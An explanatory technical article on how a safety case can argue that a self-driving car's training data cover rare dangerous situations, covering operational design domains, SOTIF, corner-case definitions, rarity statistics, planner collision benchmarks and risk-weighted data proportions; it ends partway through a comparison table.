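# Rare dangerous situations and changing roads: arguing that a self-driving car's training data are good enough

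## What does a safety case have to show about training data?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the best-known use. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply the raw input. Perception software turns that input into a description of the scene, including where the lanes run, which objects are pedestrians and how fast each one moves. Planning software uses this description to choose a path and a speed. Developers use neural networks for both perception and planning, especially perception.

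A neural network is a stack of layers of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. To train one to detect pedestrians, developers collect a dataset of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), in which each x is a camera image and each y is the right answer for it, usually a box around every pedestrian. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, describe the usual procedure. A numerical method adjusts the parameters θ step by step to make the sum

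−Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

as small as possible, which amounts to making the recorded answers as probable as possible given the recorded images. A situation that occurs nowhere in the dataset adds nothing to this sum, so nothing in the procedure rewards handling it well.

Developers divide their data into three sets. They use training data to set the network's parameters and validation data to make choices during development, such as which of several networks to keep. They hold back the test data until the end, then use them to estimate how the network will perform on new input. That estimate is useful only if the test data are independent of the other sets, and in practice teams easily lose this independence. Consecutive frames of one video are nearly identical, so putting some in the training set and others in the test set makes the network seem to perform better than it does. Willers and colleagues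 add that a team that tests on the same set many times ends up tuning the network to it.

### Data in the place of a specification

For conventional software, an engineer writes a specification of what the program must do, and a reviewer can check the code against it. Nobody can write a specification that covers pedestrians in every posture, coat and light. In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) conclude that the training data encode the functional specification instead. They also point out that code review and code coverage reveal little about a function stored in large matrices of numbers. Both are established methods of ISO 26262, the standard for failures of vehicle electronics.

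A kind of pedestrian missing from millions of training images is harder to notice than a requirement missing from a written specification. When such a pedestrian appears, the trained network still produces an output. That output may have a high confidence score, because common network designs can give arbitrarily high scores to input far from the training data.

A safety argument needs evidence about the trained network as well as its training data, because the data leave much of the network's behaviour undetermined. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, note that two networks can perform equally well on the measure used to train them and still have completely different weaknesses.

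### The operational design domain and the safety case

A developer's training data need to cover only the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the ADS is meant to drive. The usual definition, from the engineering society SAE International, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and on the traffic and road features that must be present or absent. For example, an ODD might be the streets of a single city at any hour, except in snow.

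A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case", which covers other properties such as security.) A safety case starts from one broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until each rests on something a reviewer can check, such as a test result or an inspection record. It also states its assumptions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) applies the method to a newer design, vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into driving actions.

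*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK assists a driver, so it is not an ADS, but it is small enough to make the logic of the case easy to follow. The ODD is a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. One claim in the case is that the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. In a test on 92,592 images of simulated people whom the developers had kept out of training, it missed 165, or 0.18%. To avoid braking for objects that are not people, SMIRK also has a "safety cage", a second network that rejects input unlike the training data. With the cage switched on, misses rise to 3.2%, which is still within the 7% limit.

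The same test data contain a slice (a subset whose members share a stated property) of 1,031 images in which something partly hides the pedestrian. The detector missed 16% of these pedestrians without the cage and 22% with it. Without the cage, it missed 165, the same number as it missed within 50 m overall, which suggests that almost every close-range failure involved a partly hidden person. The average miss rate still met the requirement because such images were scarce. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness in their log of erroneous behaviour and judged the requirements met.

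In a safety case, claims about the data support the claim about the detector. One of SMIRK's data requirements asks for pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m, and the evidence is a plot of the distances in the dataset. Another asks for pedestrians at different levels of occlusion. The dataset contained them, but detection was still poor. The training data contained no children, yet the detector with its cage found 99.4% of the children within 80 m. A detector can therefore do badly on cases that are in its training data and well on cases that are not, at least in a simulator where, according to SMIRK's developers, little varies between scenes apart from the clouds.

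### An argument for a full driving system

Burton and colleagues sketched the corresponding argument for a self-driving car that uses a network to detect objects in camera images. Their top claim is that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in object detection is acceptable. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all measures are taken, and a functional insufficiency is a weakness in what the function can do, rather than a broken part.

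The claim that training data are good enough has meaning only against stated requirements. Burton and colleagues suggest requiring the car to locate people from a distance X₁, with a lateral accuracy X₂, a miss rate X₃ and a false alarm rate X₄, where these values may depend on the car's speed. The claim also depends on assumptions, including one about which objects occur on the road and how often. That assumption is itself a factual claim, and it can go out of date.

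Five sub-goals support the top claim. Two of them concern the subject here directly:

- The environment is well defined and the training data reflect it.
- The function is robust against distributional shift, meaning that it continues to perform when the environment departs from the one in the training data.

Burton and colleagues regard this shift as inevitable, because vehicles and pedestrians change in appearance over the years and human drivers will adjust their behaviour once they share the road with automated cars. The other sub-goals cover uniform behaviour across critical classes of situation, differences between the computers used for training and those in the car, and changes to the vehicle such as a new lens or mounting height.

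Burton and colleagues propose three kinds of criteria as evidence that the data reflect the environment. The first is *volume*, which means having enough data to give a statistically relevant spread of scenarios and to let the parameters settle. The second is *coverage of known critical scenarios*. Engineers should use physics, experience and earlier tests to list the classes of situation that matter, then make sure the data include each one, recording it or generating it artificially if necessary. The third is *minimisation of unknown critical scenarios*, which involve dangerous combinations that nobody has identified at design time. For these, Burton and colleagues recommend systematically dividing the data into classes, together with statistical coverage during training and validation.

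Some of the criteria are much easier for a reviewer to check than others. Volume is the easiest to report but probably the least informative, since another million kilometres of quiet motorway add almost nothing about children near a school. A reviewer can go through a list of known scenarios item by item but cannot do this for unknown ones, as the wording "minimisation" rather than "coverage" implies. Burton and colleagues set no threshold for any of the criteria and do not present their example as a comprehensive safety case. Three years later, Willers and colleagues still called it an open question when a developer has dealt with a given concern sufficiently. Standards have since become more explicit. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, treats data as a safety-critical artefact. According to *A Scalable Framework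 for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), it also includes checks on data quality and coverage.

### From a gap in the data to a hazard

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A car can also be dangerous when every part works as built, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers that case. Its aim is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, whether they lie in the specification or in the performance of the system. The standard describes a causal chain:

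1. A *triggering condition* arises in the world.
2. It activates a *functional insufficiency* in some element of the system.
3. The element then produces a wrong or missing result, an *output insufficiency*.
4. This may lead to *hazardous behaviour* of the vehicle.

Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with a road sign. Suppose a sign within the ODD requires drivers to stop, but the training data contain no sign like it. The network has therefore not learned to recognise such signs, which is the functional insufficiency. When the car encounters one (the triggering condition), the network fails to recognise it (the output insufficiency), and the car may not stop. But if the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, the car stops and no hazard follows.

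The chain is useful to a safety argument because developers can break it in more than one place. They can add the sign to the training data, and they can monitor for unfamiliar input during operation so that the car responds cautiously. But they need to identify the cause of a failure correctly. A network may also miss an ordinary stop sign because somebody has stuck a specially designed pattern on it. The output insufficiency is the same, but more pictures of rare signs would not fix it. This is why Abrecht and colleagues prefer to organise the argument around the sources of failure rather than the failures themselves.

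### Nine concerns, then fourteen

In 2020, Willers and colleagues at the supplier Robert Bosch listed nine such sources, which they called "safety concerns". Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch and including some of the same authors, revised the list to fourteen concerns and sorted them by origin.

| Willers and colleagues | Abrecht and colleagues | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution is a poor approximation of the real world | Limited specifiability of the ODD | Open world |
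| | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Open world |
| | Susceptibility to data biases | Data preparation |
| | Domain mismatch | Data preparation |
| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Open world |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility | Network |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Evaluation |
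| Unreliable confidence information | Difficulty of quantifying uncertainty | Network |
| Brittleness (small changes of input alter the output) | Brittleness | Network |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | Data preparation |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | Data preparation |
| Safety insufficiently considered in metrics | Performance evaluation that ignores safety | Evaluation |
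| (none) | Idiosyncrasies of model building | Network |
| (none) | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Evaluation |

Most of the growth comes from one 2020 entry, "the data do not match the world", which by 2024 had become four concerns that call for different work. Engineers may be unable to describe the ODD in enough detail, or they may describe it well but record too little of it. They may also introduce a bias through a choice such as where to drive the recording cars, or use data that differ from the car's real input because another type of camera produced them.

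Rare situations fall under both ODD coverage, because the data may lack them, and evaluation, because a test set with few of them cannot show how the network responds. A rare situation is not necessarily hard for the network, even if it was absent from the training data.

Engineers drew up both lists using their own judgement and refined them in discussion with other specialists. Because the lists are not based on accident counts, they are good evidence of what can go wrong but do not show how often it happens. They apply to perception networks trained on labelled data, and Abrecht and colleagues expect additional problems for systems that learn to drive end to end.

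### What "the data match the world" means

An ODD is a description in words. Engineers can use it to form an *ODD distribution*, which describes how often it rains, how often a wheelchair user crosses, and how often both happen together after dark. The network instead receives pixels from a camera or points from a lidar. The *sensor data distribution* describes how often each possible array of pixels or points occurs. Each sensor has its own distribution, even when all the sensors view the same street.

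The sensor data distribution covers far more possibilities than the ODD distribution. SMIRK's camera delivers images of 752 by 480 pixels. In greyscale, with 256 levels, that allows 256^360,960 different images, a number with more than 860,000 digits. Nobody can list them all, so developers describe the required coverage in words and check the data against that description. A dataset can pass this check and still lack some texture or contrast that affects the network's output. Willers and colleagues therefore recommend a second step, in which another model analyses the raw data for regions that the recordings have missed. Abrecht and colleagues advise recording under many different real conditions, so that the details nobody specified vary at random. Both measures help, but even with them, a check of the ODD distribution doesn't prove that the dataset covers the sensor data distribution.

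Both distributions can also differ between development and service. One reason is distributional shift over time, or drift. The standard example is the electric scooter, which is missing from many detection datasets. A network trained on such data would generally class the rider as a pedestrian. Changing fashions, ageing sensors and the seasons also cause drift. Another reason is domain mismatch, which comes from how or where the data were produced, for example with a different camera or image-processing step, in a simulator, or in a city with other road markings.

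The same statistical tools may detect both domain mismatch and drift, but a developer has more control over mismatch. Mismatch already exists on the day of release, so a careful comparison of development data with data from the finished car can reveal it beforehand. Drift starts outside the technical system, where the developer cannot control it, and no comparison made before release can rule it out. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Abrecht and colleagues count the seasons as drift, but a team that records for a full year can treat winter as a matter of coverage.

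A formula helps to separate what the developer has to defend. Abrecht and colleagues give the usual account of risk as exposure times severity, that is, how often a situation occurs and how bad the harm is. Let p_t(s) be the probability of meeting a situation of kind s at time t, q_t(s) the probability that the system handles it wrongly, and c(s) the harm that follows. The residual risk is then

R(t) = Σ_s p_t(s) · q_t(s) · c(s).

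The *coverage* claim is that, on the day of release, the data contain enough examples of the ODD's dangerous situations and object classes, with enough variety, for the network to learn them and for developers to measure q. The claim also requires that situations nobody listed add little to the sum.

The *persistence* claim is that R(t) stays acceptable every day after that, or that the developer notices in time when it does not, and acts. As streets change, p and q change too, and new kinds of situation enter the sum. Burton, in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, says that a perfect argument at design time will never be possible, so developers must monitor performance in the field. ISO likewise extends its 2022 standard to the operation phase.

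## Which driving situations are critical, and why do the data hold so few of them?

The coverage claim is about the dangerous situations in the ODD, so a developer who makes it must specify them. Engineers speak of corner cases, edge cases, long-tail scenarios and safety-critical scenarios, often interchangeably. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* that safety-critical scenarios have no clear definition. Their own definition includes severe weather, badly exposed camera images, patterns designed to fool a detector, and other vehicles on a collision course, which have little in common except that they cause problems.

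The terms mix up four properties:

- A situation is *rare* if cars in the ODD seldom meet it, so that p_t(s) in the risk formula is small.
- It is *critical* if a wrong or late response is likely to cause harm, however often it occurs.
- It is *unknown* if the designers never thought of it, so that it appears on none of their lists.
- It is *unlike the training data* if the recordings contain nothing close to it.

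These properties can come apart, as four examples show (for a country that drives on the right):

| Situation | Rare | Critical | Unknown to the designers | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs out from between parked cars | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the dataset |
| A parked van covered in artificial grass | Yes | Hardly | Probably | Probably |
| A flooded lane | In most places | Yes | No | Often |
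| A left turn across oncoming traffic | No | Yes | No | No |

Any engineer would list the child as a danger, and SMIRK's success with simulated children suggests that the child may not even look unfamiliar to the network. But the child comes into view late, so the car needs to have slowed down beforehand. The grass-covered van is far stranger, but a car that treats it as a parked vehicle will be safe. A dataset may hold thousands of left turns, yet misjudging a gap during one can still kill someone.

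A team can therefore add many unusual scenes to its dataset but little information about danger. Recording more driving can make a situation less unusual compared with the data without making it less dangerous on the road.

### Time to collision

Engineers have many numerical measures of criticality. The simplest is time to collision (TTC), the time left before impact if both parties keep their present speed and course:

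TTC = distance between them ÷ speed at which the distance shrinks.

A car approaching a stationary lorry at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has a time to collision (TTC) of 4 seconds when it is 60 m away. If it does not brake, two seconds later it is 30 m away and the TTC is 2 seconds. Braking firmly at 7 m/s², the car needs 15² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16 m to stop, so it has a little under a second left in which to start braking. At 30 m/s, a TTC of 2 seconds corresponds to 60 m, but the car needs 64 m to stop. A TTC of 2 seconds therefore leaves enough room to brake at town speeds but not at motorway speeds, where the car can avoid the lorry only by steering around it.

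TTC also misses some dangers. If a car follows another at the same speed with a gap of 5 m, the gap does not shrink and the TTC is infinite, although the follower will crash if the leader brakes hard. A child behind a parked van has no measurable TTC until the child is visible. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) observe in *WOD-E2E* that TTC is hard to compute for obstacles without a definite shape, such as a flock of birds.

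The car's earlier driving also affects the time to collision (TTC). Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars 10 m ahead and the car takes half a second to react. At 10 m/s, the car needs about 12 m to stop and hits the child. At 5 m/s, it needs a little over 4 m. An engineer who searches recordings for low TTC values will find the near misses of drivers who went too fast, but miss the drivers who saw the parked cars and slowed down, who are arguably the better examples to learn from.

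### Corner cases by list and by density

In 2020, Breitenstein and colleagues proposed sorting corner cases in camera perception by level. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the scheme runs from faults in single pixels, through changes that affect the whole image, such as weather, to scenarios that unfold over time and may end in a collision. Heidecker and colleagues extended the idea to other sensors, with six levels (hardware, physical, domain, object, scene and scenario) spread over a sensor layer, a content layer and a temporal layer. An overexposed image, a foggy street and an unfamiliar animal in the road thus fall on different levels, and engineers can check each level for cases they have missed.

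*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) criticizes such schemes for ignoring the data the network was trained on. One earlier scheme classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, but BMW and Daimler sell systems that take over the driving only in traffic jams, so for them a jam is the normal case.

Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by the training data instead. Let P_D be the distribution of sensor readings x and labels y in the dataset D. A new observation (x, y) is a corner case if and only if

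P_D(x, y) ≈ 0,

meaning that it falls where the training data are very thin. They describe two types. In a *semantic* corner case, something new appears in an otherwise familiar picture. In a *covariate* corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole picture has changed, as it does in fog. For a network trained only on clear-weather city streets, an aeroplane on the road would be the semantic type and a foggy street the covariate type. Once the developer adds foggy streets to the training data, fog is no longer a corner case.

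For a coverage argument, this is better than a fixed list because it ties the gap to a particular dataset and shows what to collect. But it has three weaknesses.

The definition does not depend on harm, so it includes the grass-covered van but not the left turn. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their types covers risky situations already in the training data or dangers that no single image contains, such as the child who might be standing behind the parked cars. They leave these to future work.

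The condition "≈ 0" also needs a threshold and a measure of similarity. No new photograph matches a recorded one pixel for pixel, so requiring an exact match would make every new image a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues propose estimating the density from distances in a trained network's internal representation. Whether a scene counts as a corner case then depends partly on that network, which may represent two scenes as similar even though they require different driving.

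A situation can stop being a corner case before the network can handle it, as SMIRK's trouble with partly hidden pedestrians showed. A low density is therefore a good reason to collect more data, but an adequate one is not evidence that the network has learned what to do.

### How seldom the dangerous situations occur

The main reason for the shortage is that most driving is uneventful. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the consequence for testing in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers at the time were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose an ADS has exactly that death rate, R = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and that every mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − R)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than R, a developer needs enough death-free miles to bring this probability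 down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − R) ≈ 3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, which is enough only if nobody dies. To estimate a rate near R to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, a developer needs to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which requires 8.8 billion miles of driving.

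The calculation assumes that neither the software nor the roads change, though both certainly would over twelve years. It also covers only deaths. Crashes that injure people or damage cars are much more frequent, so a robotaxi fleet can gather statistical evidence about them far sooner. At the human death rate, 275 million miles of training recordings would contain about three deaths, too few to teach a network much about the many ways people die on roads.

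### What the 0.03% figure measures

Near misses and awkward encounters are more common than deaths but still rare. The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (WOD-E2E) consists of 4,021 short recordings of long-tail situations, which Xu and colleagues say occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%.

The figure comes from a check of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.108%, as possible long-tail driving, and human reviewers kept 30% of the filtered material. That leaves about 2,070 miles, which is 0.032% of the total or roughly one mile in 3,100, so "about 0.03%" would be more accurate than "less than 0.03%".

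This is the share of *miles* that met Waymo's criteria, not a measure of how often cars nearly crash. The criteria include cyclists losing control and pedestrians who force an emergency manoeuvre, but also a group of cyclists, a lane merge on a freeway and a uniformed person directing traffic. Many of these situations call for care but are not emergencies, so truly critical ones are presumably rarer still. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) blur this distinction in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, which cites WOD-E2E for the statement that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving *time*. A share of time would differ, since a car that crawls past roadworks covers few miles in many minutes.

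The figure may also be too low by its own criteria, because the human reviewers saw only the cases that the filters had picked out. They judged 30% of those cases genuine, but they could not count the genuine cases that the filters had missed.

### Why collecting more does not simply fix it

Developers cannot make up the shortage by staging dangerous situations on public roads. Seyam and colleagues write that safety, cost and law prevent anyone from doing this at scale. No one may send a child in front of a moving car or have a driver run a red light at a busy junction. Using dummies on a closed track avoids the danger, but each run takes time to set up and the surroundings don't look like a public road.

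Developers also lose footage of some of the rare situations that their cars do meet. A car with several cameras produces far more video than a company can review, so software commonly saves or flags a clip when a trigger such as hard braking occurs. If the car fails to detect a hazard and drives past it by luck, it does not brake and the trigger does not fire, even though the network most needs correcting in these cases.

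Selecting scenes from stored recordings can miss cases in a similar way. Waymo's filters rely largely on labels produced by other software, including detected objects and their tracks. A rule that selects scenes with animals on the road will skip a scene if the detector missed the animal. Xu and colleagues partly address this by also using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to search the database for unusual objects, and by selecting some scenes by hand.

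Labelling can lose more of these situations, because an annotator with a fixed list of classes must put an unfamiliar object into the nearest class or leave it out. For planning, people also have to decide what the car should have done, which may differ from what the recorded driver did. Waymo's raters pick the moment when the danger becomes visible, then score three possible paths from 0 to 10.

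The losses at each stage multiply, so if triggers catch half of the dangerous situations, selection keeps half of those, and annotators label four in five of the remainder correctly, only one in five of the original situations becomes a usable example. These proportions are invented, and published datasets rarely give the information needed to estimate the real ones.

### The heavy tail

In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the number of different kinds of dangerous situations matters as much as their total frequency. The argument so far has not distinguished between kinds.

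Suppose that once every million miles, a car meets a situation it cannot handle. That rate could come from ten kinds of situation that each occur once every 10 million miles, or from 10,000 kinds that each occur once every 10 billion miles. Now suppose that in each case a fleet drives 100 million miles, and its developers fix every problem the first time it appears.

In the world with ten kinds, the fleet would meet each kind ten times on average over that distance, so the developers would almost certainly find and fix them all. In the world with 10,000 kinds, the fleet would have about 100 unpleasant surprises, nearly all of them different. Fixing those would remove only about 1% of the risk, and the next surprise would still come after about another million miles.

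A distribution has a heavy tail when very many rare kinds of event together hold a large share of the probability. If road hazards are distributed this way, collecting data and fixing the problems found will improve safety quickly at first, but then progress will almost stop, possibly before the system is safe enough. A developer can get some idea of whether the tail is heavy by checking how often the same surprises recur, and statistical methods can turn such counts into estimates of what remains unseen.

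Koopman's argument depends on each fix solving only one kind of problem, which seems too pessimistic. A car that stops for any solid object in its lane does not need separate training on sofas, fridges and ladders. That rule covers a great deal of debris but does not help with an oncoming car that has drifted into the lane, so how far a fix generalises matters and differs between hazards. The argument is best read as a warning that a falling failure rate during the first million miles is weak evidence that the rate will keep falling.

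### The curse of rarity

Rarity makes training harder as well as testing. Liu and Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Most driving data contain almost no information about how to avoid a crash, so the learning procedure gets only a weak, noisy signal from the few examples that do.

A small calculation illustrates the problem. Developers usually train a network on random batches of examples and adjust its parameters after each batch. Let each batch hold 256 examples and let 0.03% of all examples be critical, borrowing Waymo's figure only for its size. The probability that a batch contains at least one critical example is

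1 − 0.9997²⁵⁶ ≈ 7%.

About 93 in every 100 adjustments then reflect only ordinary driving. When a batch does contain a critical example, it usually contains just one, and the adjustment depends heavily on which example that is.

More data reduce the noise, but slowly. If a fraction p of n examples is critical and the rest add neither signal nor noise, the relative error in the average signal is roughly 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes np = 100 critical examples, or about 333,000 total examples at p = 0.03%. Ordinary examples do add noise, so the true requirement is higher.

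As with SMIRK, an average score can hide the resulting weakness. A network that fails on every critical example but handles all the ordinary ones correctly is still right 99.97% of the time. Developers can give the critical examples more weight, but this repeats the same hundred emergencies without adding new ones.

### How current planners behave in critical situations

Researchers have measured the effect on end-to-end planners, trained systems that turn camera images into a path for the next few seconds. Four research planners (UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive) appear in most of the comparisons. Their developers trained the versions tested here on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recordings of ordinary driving, each about 20 seconds long, with no collisions.

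Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, took the nuScenes validation recordings and changed the behaviour of one nearby vehicle. A search procedure looked for physically possible movements, such as a sudden cut-in, that brought this vehicle close to the test car without hitting it. An image generator then produced matching video from all six cameras. The team discarded any scene in which the test car's original path would have led to a collision, so every remaining scene had a safe solution. To check whether artificial video alone would upset the planners, they also re-rendered the unaltered recordings. These are the shares of planned paths that hit something, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds:

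| Planner | Original recordings | Re-rendered recordings | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The rates in adversarial scenes are about 10 to 27 times those on the original recordings and about 7 to 19 times those on the re-rendered recordings. The re-rendered recordings are a fairer baseline because they share the artificial look of the adversarial scenes. But Challenger is an open-loop test, which means the video does not change in response to the path the planner proposes. It therefore cannot show whether a planner would correct a bad plan half a second later, or whether small errors would build up into a crash.

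In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planner's path, and the next camera images depend on where it has gone. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) builds such a test from 14 nuScenes recordings, using a neural renderer trained on each recording to produce images from the car's new positions. The researchers place another vehicle so that the test car will collide with it in about 4 seconds if the test car does nothing. The other vehicle is stationary in the lane, oncoming in the wrong lane, or crossing from the side. They run each scenario 100 times with small random changes. The collision rate is the percentage of runs that end in a collision, as *PrismAD* (2026) defines it; the original NeuroNCAP paper accidentally states the reverse.

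For comparison, Ljungbergh and colleagues wrote a very simple program that keeps the car at a constant speed and brakes when an object ahead is less than 2 seconds away. They also tested UniAD and VAD with and without a correction step, which adjusts the planned path to avoid objects the system itself has detected. More recent rates come from Seyam and colleagues, *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) and *AutoVLA-D* (2026), which introduces a planner based on a vision-language model.

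| Planner | Source of the figure | NeuroNCAP collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple braking program | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 69–70% |
| UniAD, no correction step | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 88.6% |
| UniAD, with correction step | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 68.7% |
| UniAD | Theocharous and colleagues | 66.7% |
| VAD, no correction step | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 92.5% |
| VAD, with correction step | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 50.7% |
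| SparseDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 28.0% |
| SparseDrive | Theocharous and colleagues | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive | *AutoVLA-D* | 94% |
| DiffusionDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 37.5% |
| AutoVLA-D | *AutoVLA-D* | 36% |

Planners that almost never hit anything on ordinary recordings crash in a quarter to nine-tenths of these emergencies. In the 2024 tests, UniAD with its correction step did no better overall than the simple braking program. The braking program hit the stationary vehicle in fewer than 10% of runs but crashed every time in the oncoming and crossing scenarios.

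The three figures for SparseDrive differ too much for any one of them to be quoted alone. Both 28.0% and 52.7% give the three scenario types equal weight, so averaging does not explain the gap between them. The gap is widest in the easiest scenario, the one with a stationary vehicle. Theocharous and colleagues report collisions in 56.3% of runs there, while Seyam and colleagues report an average score of 4.935. A run without a collision scores 5 and a run with one scores at most 4, so no more than 6.5% of the runs by Seyam and colleagues can have ended in a collision. Neither paper explains the difference. *AutoVLA-D* lists UniAD at 89%, which matches the uncorrected result from 2024, so the third SparseDrive figure, 94%, may also come from a run without a correction step. A safety case that cites a NeuroNCAP rate would have to state exactly which version and settings produced it.

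The studies agree more closely on what goes wrong. Ljungbergh and colleagues found that UniAD and VAD usually detected the other vehicle and drove into it anyway. Seyam and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive had detected the threat in 95.9% of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%, counting a vehicle as detected if the planner found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m. So a dataset can contain enough oncoming cars to pass a coverage check on object classes and still lack examples of drivers getting out of their way.

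Missing examples probably don't fully explain the collisions. When Seyam and colleagues added 50 generated emergencies to the training of each planner, the collision rates of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive fell by roughly half. Theocharous and colleagues gave UniAD 100 such scenes, and its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. They suspect that the way UniAD represents possible paths makes evasive manoeuvres harder to learn, but they did not test this.

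These percentages estimate q, the probability of a wrong response, in a few kinds of situation that the researchers chose because they are dangerous. They are not crash rates for driving in general, because they don't measure p, how often a car would meet those situations. They also apply to camera-only research systems, not to the robotaxis now in service, and they cover only a narrow selection of critical situations. Ljungbergh and colleagues left out pedestrians because the NeuroNCAP renderer could not handle bodies that change shape as they move, so the test has no child running into the road.

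## In what proportions should dangerous situations and object classes appear?

A developer has a fixed budget for recording and labelling. Another thousand clips of children near parked cars mean a thousand fewer of something else, so the developer must decide on the proportions as well as the total. There are three obvious rules:

- *Natural frequency:* each situation has the same share of the dataset as it has of driving in the ODD.
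- *Equal shares:* every situation or object class on a list gets the same number of examples.
- *Risk-weighted shares:* a situation gets more examples the more often it occurs and the more harm a mistake in it causes.

If a team records at random and keeps everything, each situation appears in the data as often as it does in driving. Some researchers keep these proportions on purpose. *SCOUT* (2025), a method for assessing scenario coverage, uses 90,000 scenes from a working fleet and does not correct the imbalance among its 68 types of traffic conflict. Averages over such data are easy to interpret, but a million examples include only 1,000 of a situation that makes up 0.1% of driving.

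Equal shares remove that shortage but depend heavily on how engineers divide the list. If they split "cyclist" into ten types, cyclists get ten times as much data, although nothing on the road has changed. Only risk-weighted shares account for harm, but they require estimates of severity, which nobody has measured well.

### Why ordinary training neglects rare, severe cases

For a fixed moment in time, the risk formula is

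R = Σ_s p_s · c_s · q_s,

with exposure p_s, severity c_s and error rate q_s as before. Abrecht and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives every example the same weight. If ℓ_s is the network's average loss in situation s, training on randomly recorded data therefore minimises

Σ_s p_s · ℓ_s.

The recordings reflect exposure (how often each situation occurs), but training ignores severity (how much harm could result). The usual loss function penalizes labelling a bus as a truck the same as labelling a person as road.

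If a situation makes up 0.1% of driving, and a mistake in it does 100 times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere, then at equal error rates it accounts for 9% of the risk but only 0.1% of the training loss. Some ordinary but important manoeuvres are also rare in driving logs. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found hard braking in about 1.5% of frames and setting off from rest in about 2.8%.

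A developer can account for severity by weighting the loss on each example accordingly, or by showing the network severe examples more often than they occur. Abrecht and colleagues call the second method an "adjusted exposure".

### How much data a rare case earns

A simple model gives an idea of the right size of the adjustment. Suppose that the error rate in situation s falls with the number of examples n_s as

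q_s = a_s · n_s^(−b).

Here a_s is how hard the situation is to learn, and b is how quickly the error rate falls with more data. If b = 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the error rate. Suppose also that examples of one situation don't affect the error rate in any other, and that the developer can obtain N examples in total.

One more example of situation s then lowers the risk by about b · p_s · c_s · a_s · n_s^(−b−1). If an extra child lowers the risk by more than an extra left turn, the developer should swap a left turn for a child. At the best division no swap helps, so the gain from one more example is the same for every situation. Solving for n_s gives

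n_s ∝ (p_s · c_s · a_s)^(1/(1+b)).

For the situation with exposure 0.001 and severity 100, we can treat the rest of driving as a single common situation of severity 1 and assume both are equally hard to learn, with b = 0.5. The products p·c are then 0.1 and 0.999, and the exponent is 2/3. Since 0.1^(2/3) ≈ 0.215 and 0.999^(2/3) ≈ 0.999, the rare situation should make up 0.215 ÷ (0.215 + 0.999) ≈ 18% of the data, or 177 times its natural share.

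| Rule | Rare situation's share of the data | Total risk (lowest possible = 100) | Rare situation's share of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 0.1% | 311 | 76% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 116 | 9% |
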